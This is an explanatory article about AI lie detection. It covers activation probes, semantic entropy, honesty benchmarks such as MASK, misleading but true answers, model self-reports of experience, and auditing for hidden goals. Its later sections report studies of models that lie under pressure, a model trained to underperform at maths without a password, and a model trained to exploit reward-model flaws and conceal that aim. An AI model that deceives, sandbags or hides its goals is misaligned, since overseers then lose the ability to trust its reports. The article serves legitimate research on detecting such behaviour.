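| DROP (questions about a passage) | 500 | 8.6% | 24.0% | 66.8% | 0.6% |

The checks differed between benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. The trivia figure probably overstates how common settled false beliefs are. A score of 0.25 corresponds to odds of three to one in favour of the wrong answer, and a model that is only guessing might favour it that strongly. The researchers also did not check whether the model kept its wrong answer in other contexts.

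### Measuring disagreement among repeated answers

One way to look for errors without an answer key is to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. The method samples a number of answers, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

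H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. If five answers name Sydney, three name Melbourne and two name Canberra, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten name Sydney in different words, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten named Canberra.

Semantic entropy should therefore detect many guesses, along with slips that occur on only some attempts. It can't distinguish a settled false belief from settled knowledge, because both produce the same answer every time. It also misses slips that recur on every attempt. Cho and colleagues describe the same limitation, saying that the method measures uncertainty rather than correctness, and Tong and colleagues expect such methods to detect wrong knowledge poorly.

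Tong and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method's AUROC was 0.71 on trivia and 0.75 on questions about a passage, but only 0.53 on Scientist QA, where half of the errors are slips and most of those recur. On the maths problems, semantic entropy scored 0.50 while SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated answers, scored 0.79, so the result also depends on how a method measures disagreement between answers.

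### Evidence that activations show errors the output hides

The objection is also the title of a 2025 paper by Orgad and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the study trained probes on activations at the words containing the exact answer and found that models sometimes encode a correct answer while generating a wrong one. The same source reports that Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compared scores for candidate answers based on activations with scores based on output probabilities, and measured a relative gap of 40% on factual questions.

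Cho and colleagues report some of the largest differences. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. They gave a model each question with one of its answers, recorded the activation at the end, and trained a correctness probe, which they tested on new questions. For comparison, they measured semantic entropy and P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether an answer is true.

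| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Across all 11 models in the study, the probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. The subject of the question can't explain these scores, because every question has both right and wrong answers. Answer length doesn't explain them either, since a probe that received only the length scored 0.54.

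The result for Qwen2-7B is the most informative because its P(True) usually works well. On three sets of more ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on activations, and the gap between them was large only on the misconceptions.

The chat version of Qwen2-7B also got 56% of these questions wrong when it wrote its own answers. Suppose it sincerely believed the misconception on those questions and the right answer on the rest. A probe that perfectly matched its beliefs would rank the wrong answer higher on most questions and have an AUROC of about 0.44. The actual probe scored 0.94. If those errors really were beliefs, the model's activations contained a lot of information about the truth beyond what it believed.

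But the researchers supplied the answers that the probes scored, and they did not sort them by what the model believed. Some of the model's own errors were probably slips or guesses. If the model represented a misconception as false but P(True) failed to show this, the probe was still detecting what the model believed. The probe may also have learned how misconceptions are usually worded. For example, correct answers to questions about superstitions might usually say that nothing will happen.

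Cho and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. Adding the direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered freely lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. A random direction had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore plays some part in producing answers, but adding it left about 13 in 14 errors. The errors that disappeared may have been slips, or questions on which the model was almost undecided.

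### A wrong step in the model's working

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied errors in two- to four-step arithmetic. They wrote 500 problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong number, such as the correct value plus one. They trained probes to tell corrupted working from correct working.

The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 on all five models. When the researchers left one type of error out of training, the probes still scored above 0.91 on that type. The best measure of uncertainty in the models' outputs scored only between 0.57 and 0.69, and the four models that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their replies.

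Goel and colleagues then used the same probes to predict whether the wrong number would lead to a wrong final answer. The AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. In another test, they had the model redo the corrupted step. The probes then flagged errors much less often, but accuracy did not improve.

This is only modest evidence against using activations to predict failure. The probes had learned to detect corrupted working, and a probe trained on failures might have done better. The models without extended reasoning also solved only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems, and the wrong numbers lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so there may have been few additional failures to predict.

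The detection result concerns errors that are close to slips. The prompt contains the figures, so a model can find a wrong number by redoing the sum. If it doesn't correct the number, it has failed to use information it has. Model B's mistake about Sydney is different, because the right answer is not in the question or, as far as anyone knows, in the model's memory.

### Knowledge that was already in the output

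Researchers noticed early on that when a probe disagrees with a model's answer, it need not mean that the model is hiding something. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct questions on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small, early models. Probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, but for GPT-J the advantage ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 20.

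Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model each do better on different questions.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers took this label from earlier work and did not claim that the models meant to deceive.

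Only one of the three sets contained many cases of "deception". Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers and questioned it directly, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two sets and lost by 1.7 points on the third.

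*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows that a model's output can contain the right verdict even when every answer is the same. The study gave Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model always said yes, so it was right 50% of the time, while a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

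But the model gave "yes" a higher probability for some conclusions than for others. If it gives "yes" a probability of 99% for valid conclusions and 90% for invalid ones, it will answer yes to both, but a cut-off at 95% would separate them. In the experiment, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. On the 8-billion-weight version, the AUROC was 0.980 for the output and 0.989 for the probe.

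Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore visible in the answer probabilities, although a little was not. The version with 4 billion weights misjudged 82 of the conclusions, and a probe judged 63% of those correctly. The probe also misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

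These errors are also mostly slips, because the premises were in the prompt and the model had done enough of the reasoning to rank the conclusions. Another task in the study is closer to guessing. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended up at a given position. On paths of four to six moves, which the smallest model couldn't follow, the output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On paths of two or three moves, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe found almost nothing when the model had not worked out the answer. A probe might still detect that a model is guessing, but it would detect the same doubt when the guess was correct.

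### Correctness or the model's own judgement

If a probe does find information that the output lacks, that information may still not be about correctness. Lu's probes, described earlier, learned from correctness labels but usually scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu explains this with a general version of the two-number example used earlier for truth probes. One part of the activation is c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, and the other is j for an answer the model endorses and −j for one it rejects. A probe trained on endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones learns the direction 2(c + j). The score for a wrong, endorsed answer minus the score for a right, rejected one is then:

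2(j − c) · 2(c + j) = 4(|j|² − |c|²)

If j is longer than c, the probe scores the wrong answer higher. When tested on a new subject, Lu's probes trained only on correctness labels ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

This shows that the model's judgement influenced the probe more than correctness did, but not that correctness had no influence. A probe that mostly tracks judgement could still score endorsed truths somewhat higher than endorsed mistakes. The strong conclusion rules out any such difference, so even a small influence from correctness would refute it.

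Lu therefore estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, holding the other constant each time. Lu fitted them on maths and film questions and applied them to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a general exam for language models. In all 16 tests, the self-judgement direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, as expected, with AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823. The correctness direction also tended to favour the endorsed wrong answers. Its AUROCs for picking out right answers were between 0.206 and 0.487, below the chance level of 0.5. This may be because the model endorses right answers slightly more firmly than wrong ones, so that the "correctness" direction partly measures how firmly the model endorses an answer.

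These 16 tests are more relevant to model B than Lu's tests on maths and films, which used only questions where the model's answers varied. In the 16 tests, Lu supplied every answer option and kept those the model judged with at least 70% confidence. Some of the wrong options the model endorsed could therefore be settled false beliefs, although one confident judgement doesn't show that the model would judge the option the same way again.

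Lu also cites *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang et al., 2026) as evidence that some factual errors look much like successful recall inside a model. According to its subtitle, internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". A settled false belief should also look like successful recall if the model recalls it as it would a fact.

### Topics, difficulty and transfer to new subjects

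A correctness probe can learn from its answer key which subjects the model often gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly, but only 50 of 100 film questions. A probe that flags every film answer and no geography answer has an AUROC of about 0.74 for detecting errors, even though it does no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

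*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found shortcuts like this when models wrote out their own conclusions. On the 4-billion-weight model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the activations did (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking), because these models often failed by writing fragments. Before the model had begun its answer, a few measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, also predicted correctness better than every probe on new kinds of problem.

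Testing the probe on a new subject removes much of this help, because having learned which geography questions are hard is of little use on questions about films. If the probe still gave sincere mistakes lower scores than sincere truths, the activations would have to contain some general sign of error. That sign could be the model's own doubt, so the researchers would also have to compare answers that the model gave with equal confidence.

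Probes have so far had mixed results when transferred to new sets of questions. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUROC on three other sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, although a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. This fits the suspicion that the TruthfulQA probes had partly learned the style of misconceptions.

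Training on several sets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 on instruction-tuned models. But the questions covered science, common sense and fact-checking, where Qwen2-7B's own P(True) already worked well. A probe that read only the model's belief could have transferred just as well. To learn about honest mistakes, researchers would need to train a probe on the ordinary questions and test it on misconceptions the model holds.

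Tong and colleagues trained detectors on Scientist QA and tested them, unchanged, on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which uses only activations, scored 0.61. Tong and colleagues' own detector, which scored 0.93, removes the words in the question that most affect the answer, then records how the model's preference shifts between its own answer and a competing one.

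One example is a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The model chooses Eric Clapton, who was associated with the act, instead of Rod Stewart, the correct answer. If the mention of Warner Bros. misled the model, removing it may lead the model to choose Stewart. This is good evidence that slips leave signs that carry over to new subjects. However, the detector receives both the model's answer and the competing one, and when there are only two choices, the competing answer is right whenever the model is wrong.

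### Trivia errors and settled false beliefs

Tong and colleagues' trivia results provide some evidence that settled false beliefs leave signs too. According to their labels, 47.6% of the trivia errors were of this kind. Imagine a detector that catches every other error perfectly but scores settled false beliefs exactly as it scores true answers. Its AUROC would be:

0.476 × 0.5 + 0.524 × 1 = 0.762

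Semantic entropy, which should miss settled false beliefs, had an overall AUROC of 0.708. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.840, and the detector that removes words scored 0.949. Even if the classifier had been perfect on all other errors, it would have needed an AUROC of at least 0.66 on the settled false beliefs to reach its overall score. The detector that removes words would have needed at least 0.89.

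If the labels are right, both detectors can distinguish many settled false beliefs from truths. But some of the errors labelled as settled beliefs are probably guesses, which a detector could catch by responding to uncertainty. Differences in difficulty between questions may also have helped the detectors, since the researchers trained and tested them on the same benchmark.

These errors may also differ from model B's because the trivia questions came with retrieved passages, which the researchers removed when they checked what the model knew. A passage may therefore have contained the right answer while the model still gave its own wrong one. The activations could then reflect a conflict between the passage and the model's answer, which would not exist if someone asked model B for the capital of Australia without a passage. A better test would use questions without passages, keep only the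 errors that a model repeats across many contexts, and compare them with equally confident right answers on subjects absent from the detector's training.

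## What a clean result certifies and how it is misread

A lie detector gives a clean result when it doesn't flag a statement. If the detector works, the model probably believes what it said. But a clean result can't show that the statement is true without better evidence that firmly held false beliefs leave a recognisable sign in a model's activations.

How researchers built the detector determines what a clean result supports:

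| Detector | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | The activations resemble those for known truths | Whether the resemblance comes from truth or only from belief | The activations resemble those for known falsehoods |
| CCS | The statement is on the "true" side of some consistent feature | Whether that feature is the model's belief, someone else's opinion or something unrelated | The statement is on the other side of that feature |
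| Deception probe | The activations don't resemble the training examples of deception | Honest mistakes, and lies unlike those examples | The model may be lying, or writing about deception |
| Unrelated questions | The model's later replies look like an honest model's | Honest mistakes, and lies by a model that then behaves honestly | The model seems disposed to lie |
| Did-you-lie probe or confession | The model shows no sign of regarding its answer as a lie | Honest mistakes, and faults the model doesn't recognise | The model may have lied, or may be confessing falsely |
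| Reasoning judge | The written reasoning shows no intention to deceive | Honest mistakes, and anything the model left out of its reasoning | The reasoning conflicts with the answer, or the judge misread it |
| Correctness probe | The answer resembles answers that a key marked right | Whether the model believes it, and whether the probe works on this subject | The answer resembles wrong answers, whether or not the model was lying |

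Even as evidence of sincerity, a clean result can be strong or weak. The odds of a lie change as follows:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of lies missed ÷ share of honest statements passed)

Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each test set. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. At best, then, a clean result multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.53 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.54, which cuts them by a little under half.

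### An invented example with 1,000 statements

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements. It believes 970 of them, of which 850 are true and 120 are false, and the other 30 are lies. For simplicity, suppose that every lie is false. The detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 2% of the sincere statements, whether they are true or false. On average, the result is:

| | All statements | Flagged | Passed |
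|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| False and believed | 120 | 2.4 | 117.6 |
| Lies | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 43.4 | 956.6 |
| Share that is false | 15% | 61% | 12.9% |

The detector catches most lies, cutting them from 3% of all statements to 0.6% of those it passes. But the share of false statements falls only from 15% to 12.9%. Even a perfect lie detector, which would flag all 30 lies in 1,000 statements and nothing else, would leave 120 false statements among the remaining 970, or 12.4%.

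The improvement is small because most of the false statements are honest mistakes. If the model instead made 30 honest mistakes and told 120 lies, the same detector would reduce the share of false statements from 15% to 6%, and a perfect one would reduce it to 3.4%. The lies might also matter more than the mistakes, since a user would probably rather catch one lie about a hidden security flaw than ten mistakes about film dates.

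### The missing premise

Someone who treats a clean result as evidence of truth is relying on this argument:

1. The model believes the statement.
2. The model's beliefs on this subject are mostly true.
3. So the statement is probably true.

A lie detector can support the first premise, but the second needs other evidence. In the example, the model believes 970 statements, of which 850 are true, so even a perfect lie detector can't guarantee more than 87.6% accuracy among the statements it clears. If 99% of the model's beliefs about geography and 60% of its beliefs about films were true, then 1% of the geography statements and 40% of the film statements cleared by a perfect detector would be false.

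Independently checking some of the statements can support the second premise. Suppose someone checks 100 passed statements at random and finds that 13 are false. The share of all passed statements that are false is probably between 8% and 21%. To show with similar confidence that this share was below 1%, they would need to check about 300 statements without finding an error. The result applies only to statements like those in the sample, so a model's accuracy on capital cities is weak evidence of its accuracy on drug doses.

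A model's answers are hardest to check in the cases where people most want a lie detector. Wang and colleagues point out that a model might have knowledge that no human has, or private knowledge about its own plans. A track record can still help if some answers can be checked later, such as forecasts that people can score after the events have happened.

A model's track record can give false reassurance if the model reports its beliefs faithfully on questions that people can check and lies on the rest. Clean lie detector results on the unchecked questions would be some evidence that it was still saying what it believed. The track record would then support the model's accuracy, but neither it nor the detector would show that the model was as accurate on the harder questions.

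### Error detectors described as lie detectors

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper on truth probes, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, describes their result as lie detection. But their labels recorded whether each statement was true, not whether the model believed it. Detecting errors a model makes without trying to mislead anyone is closer to hallucination detection.

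The title encourages readers to equate "false" with "lying", and so "not lying" with "true". Later work uses "lying" the same way. Berger took test questions from the same collection of statements and labelled the false answer to each one a "lie", whether or not a model knew it was false.

Cho and colleagues open their paper on correctness probes by asking whether a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital knows this is wrong. They label answers with an answer key, so a high score can't show whether the model knows.

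The confusion matters because lies and mistakes need different remedies. If model B says "Sydney" and a tool reports a lie, model B's developers might train it to be more honest, which would leave its mistaken belief about Australia's capital unchanged. Model B needs a correction or access to a reference work. A reference work won't help model C, which says "Sydney" despite knowing the right answer.

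The term "truth serum" can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues use it for a hypothetical technique that makes a model's statements truthful "to the best of its own knowledge". The closest they came was combining honesty training with prompts that encourage honesty, which raised their test models' average honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Because the training contained no facts relevant to the tests, they infer that the models already knew the truth when their answers became correct. A perfect truth serum would make model C switch to "Canberra", but model B would still say "Sydney".

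### Honesty scores and accuracy scores

Developers have also made the opposite mistake of treating accuracy as honesty. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 model card in which Anthropic defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether its models were "providing accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

They give a similar warning about the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. Scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, then rose in still larger models. The simpler explanation is that models learned the misconceptions first and the corrections later. Someone who read the scores as a measure of honesty would instead conclude that models became less honest and then more honest.

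The MASK benchmark avoids this problem by scoring honesty and accuracy separately. These are some of its results for models from early 2025 or before:

| Model | Share of examples with a lie | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 73.4% |

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it counts evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief along with honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4% in the table is not the share of facts it got right, or even the share of cases where it answered honestly. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's examples must have been evasions or cases without a consistent belief.

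A model with no stable beliefs would therefore get a perfect honesty score, and a model that sincerely believed only falsehoods could too. This may also help explain why honesty scores fell as computing power rose. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers about their beliefs, so more of their false statements could count as lies.

The scores do seem to measure something models can recognise. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its role. Its replies to the follow-up agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or dishonest.

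### A flag does not prove that a statement is false

A good lie detector should flag model D's answer of "Canberra", even though it is true, because the model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney. If the user had offered only those two cities and reversed the flagged answer, they would end up with "Sydney". Reversing a lie recovers what the model believes, which is useful only if the belief is true.

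Detectors also flag true statements by mistake. In the 1,000-statement example, 17 of the about 43 flagged statements are true and sincere. Real detectors can do much worse, especially if they respond to a reply's wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from role-played characters who deny knowledge they have. It flags nearly every reply that includes "I do not know", even when the model really doesn't know.

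A standard test can hide this problem. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct told 139 lies in the part of Liars' Bench about hazardous questions, and 125 of them were denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues could get an AUROC of 0.916 on that test by checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without looking at the model's activations.

Admissions of error are not proof of a mistake either. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do worse at maths unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model write the user's next message in some of its conversations, and checked whether this simulated user said that the solution was wrong. The simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones. If a tenth of the solutions were wrong, fewer than one in five of these objections would be correct.

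### Statements that mislead without being false

A statement can be true and sincere and still deceive. Berger gives an example from the American case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also held personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't. Since he believed what he said, a detector that compares statements with beliefs should pass his answer.

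To test whether language models can mislead without lying, Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a misleading one that wasn't false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger told the models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected from guessing.

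Berger then trained truth probes on statements labelled true or false and ran them on all the answer options. One version of the probe processed each statement alone, and the other processed it as a reply to a question. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

| Model | How the probe read the answer | False | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
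| Llama-3.1-8B | As a reply | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | As a reply | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9b | Alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9b | As a reply | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes that read statements alone missed roughly half of the misleading answers. Probes that read the answers as replies missed fewer, and Berger suggests that these probes may have learned something about deceptiveness as well as falsity. Their flags would be useful for detecting any kind of deception, but a user who took them as proof of falsity would reject many statements that were not false.

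The experiment used supplied answers and explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models mislead people in this way on their own. Berger also acknowledges that the models may have picked answers by reflex, without any strategy to deceive. The experiment still shows that a clean result can't certify that an answer is candid, even when both the answer and the model's belief are true.

### Sincere claims about experience

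It is especially hard to check whether a sincere statement is true when a model is describing its own experience. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep their focus on focusing itself, then asked each what direct subjective experience it had, if any. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of them almost never did under three other conditions, including one in which they wrote about consciousness as a topic. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which described an experience every time even without any special prompt.

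Berg and colleagues next tested whether the claims were role-play. They used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.3-70B to find features associated with deception and role-play, then strengthened or weakened these features while the model answered. They gave the model the instruction about focus, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. It said yes in 96% of trials when they weakened the features and in 16% when they strengthened them. They write that, taken at face value, this suggests models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

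Some people take this as evidence that the claims are true, but that conclusion requires three assumptions. The features have to track the model's honesty, the model has to believe the claims it makes when those features are weak, and it has to be a reliable judge of its own experience. Berg and colleagues say that they don't claim current models are conscious and that the evidence would not be enough to establish that they are.

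To support the assumption about honesty, the researchers changed the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features weakened and 0.20 with them strengthened. The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* describes TruthfulQA as a test of "truthful, non-deceptive answers". But a model that sincerely holds a misconception will also fail it, so the scores may reflect accuracy rather than honesty. The gap could also exist because strengthening the features damaged the model's answers, even if weakening them improved nothing.

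The Decoder also writes that "models" affirmed or denied consciousness depending on these features. *Claude and performative uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the researchers changed features only in Llama-3.3-70B, because they had no access to the other models' weights. Llama is a poor model to rely on here, since its false confessions to Cooney and colleagues suggest that it may have no settled beliefs about itself for a lie detector to find.

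Changing a model's activations can also make it more likely to agree in general. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a model answered yes to absurd questions up to 12% to 16% of the time after researchers altered its activations. A general tendency to agree can't explain the whole result, because Berg and colleagues altered activations in both conditions and got opposite answers. They also found that weakening the features had little effect on whether the model would produce violent, sexual or other restricted content, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply switched off its safety training.

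Even if the claims are sincere, they may be mistaken. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without internally representing this as role-play. The features for deception and role-play would then have nothing to detect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, thinks this is what happens.

Šekrst argues that a model's report about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the "I" in the report refers to the system that produced it and the state it describes helped cause the report. To find where such reports come from, Šekrst traced them through the training of two families of small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared between about 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations that taught one family to act as an assistant, compared with about 0.3 times per billion in the much larger web text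 used before that.

The finished assistant's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked the question. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered no 23 times out of 25. When it had to answer in one word without hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes 19 times. If a lie detector passed both the yes and no answers, at least some of them would be false.

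Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so these results don't show that the reports of much larger models also fail the two conditions. They do show that training can produce a fluent claim about an inner state whether or not the state exists, which is why sincerity would not be enough.

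Outside checking can't supply the missing evidence about a model's reports on its own consciousness, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how 115 models deny being conscious, states that it measures whether their self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate. A model therefore can't build up a track record of accuracy on the subject.

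### Reports about a model's own goals

Goals are easier to study than experience, because researchers can train a model to have a particular goal and then ask the model about it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for using lie detectors in this way. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing methods, even if they detect misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for now.

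Even a detector that fulfilled the strong hope would establish only that the model doesn't believe it has a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers don't want. Cooney and colleagues say it is likely possible to train a model that has such a goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. If that model denied having the goal, it would be honestly mistaken about itself.

They also give an argument for the strong hope. The most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many contexts to pursue a coherent strategy without being caught. If so, the models that a lie detector misses because they don't know their own goals may be less dangerous than the ones it can catch. Evidence of a belief could also reveal more than a single bad action does, since the action might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

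How well a clean result rules out a hidden goal depends on how likely a model with such a goal is to know about it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, 60 of those 100 know it, and all 1,000 deny it. A perfect lie detector flags the 60 that are lying and passes the other 940, of which 40 (4.3%) have a hidden goal. If 95 of the 100 knew about their goal, only 0.6% of the models that passed would have one. If 60 knew, but the detector caught only half of the lies and wrongly flagged 2% of sincere denials, 7.3% of the models that passed would have a hidden goal, compared with 10% of all models before the test.

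Nobody knows what the real figures would be. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model had also learned to hide this aim. After honesty training, it revealed the aim in 36% of its answers to open-ended questions about its goals. In the rest, it might have been lying, or it might not have understood its own behaviour well enough to describe it.

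When researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply or had it speak as a different character, it sometimes produced text suggesting that it knew about the goal. But Wang and colleagues remain unsure how much it understood, and therefore how high a lie detector could score on it. A detector with a low score may be missing lies or correctly passing honest mistakes.

Cooney and colleagues therefore consider direct tests for unwanted goals an important part of any safety programme. An auditor could ask the model in Wang and colleagues' study for a few hundred savoury recipes and count how many include chocolate. This would reveal the habit even if the model sincerely denied having it.
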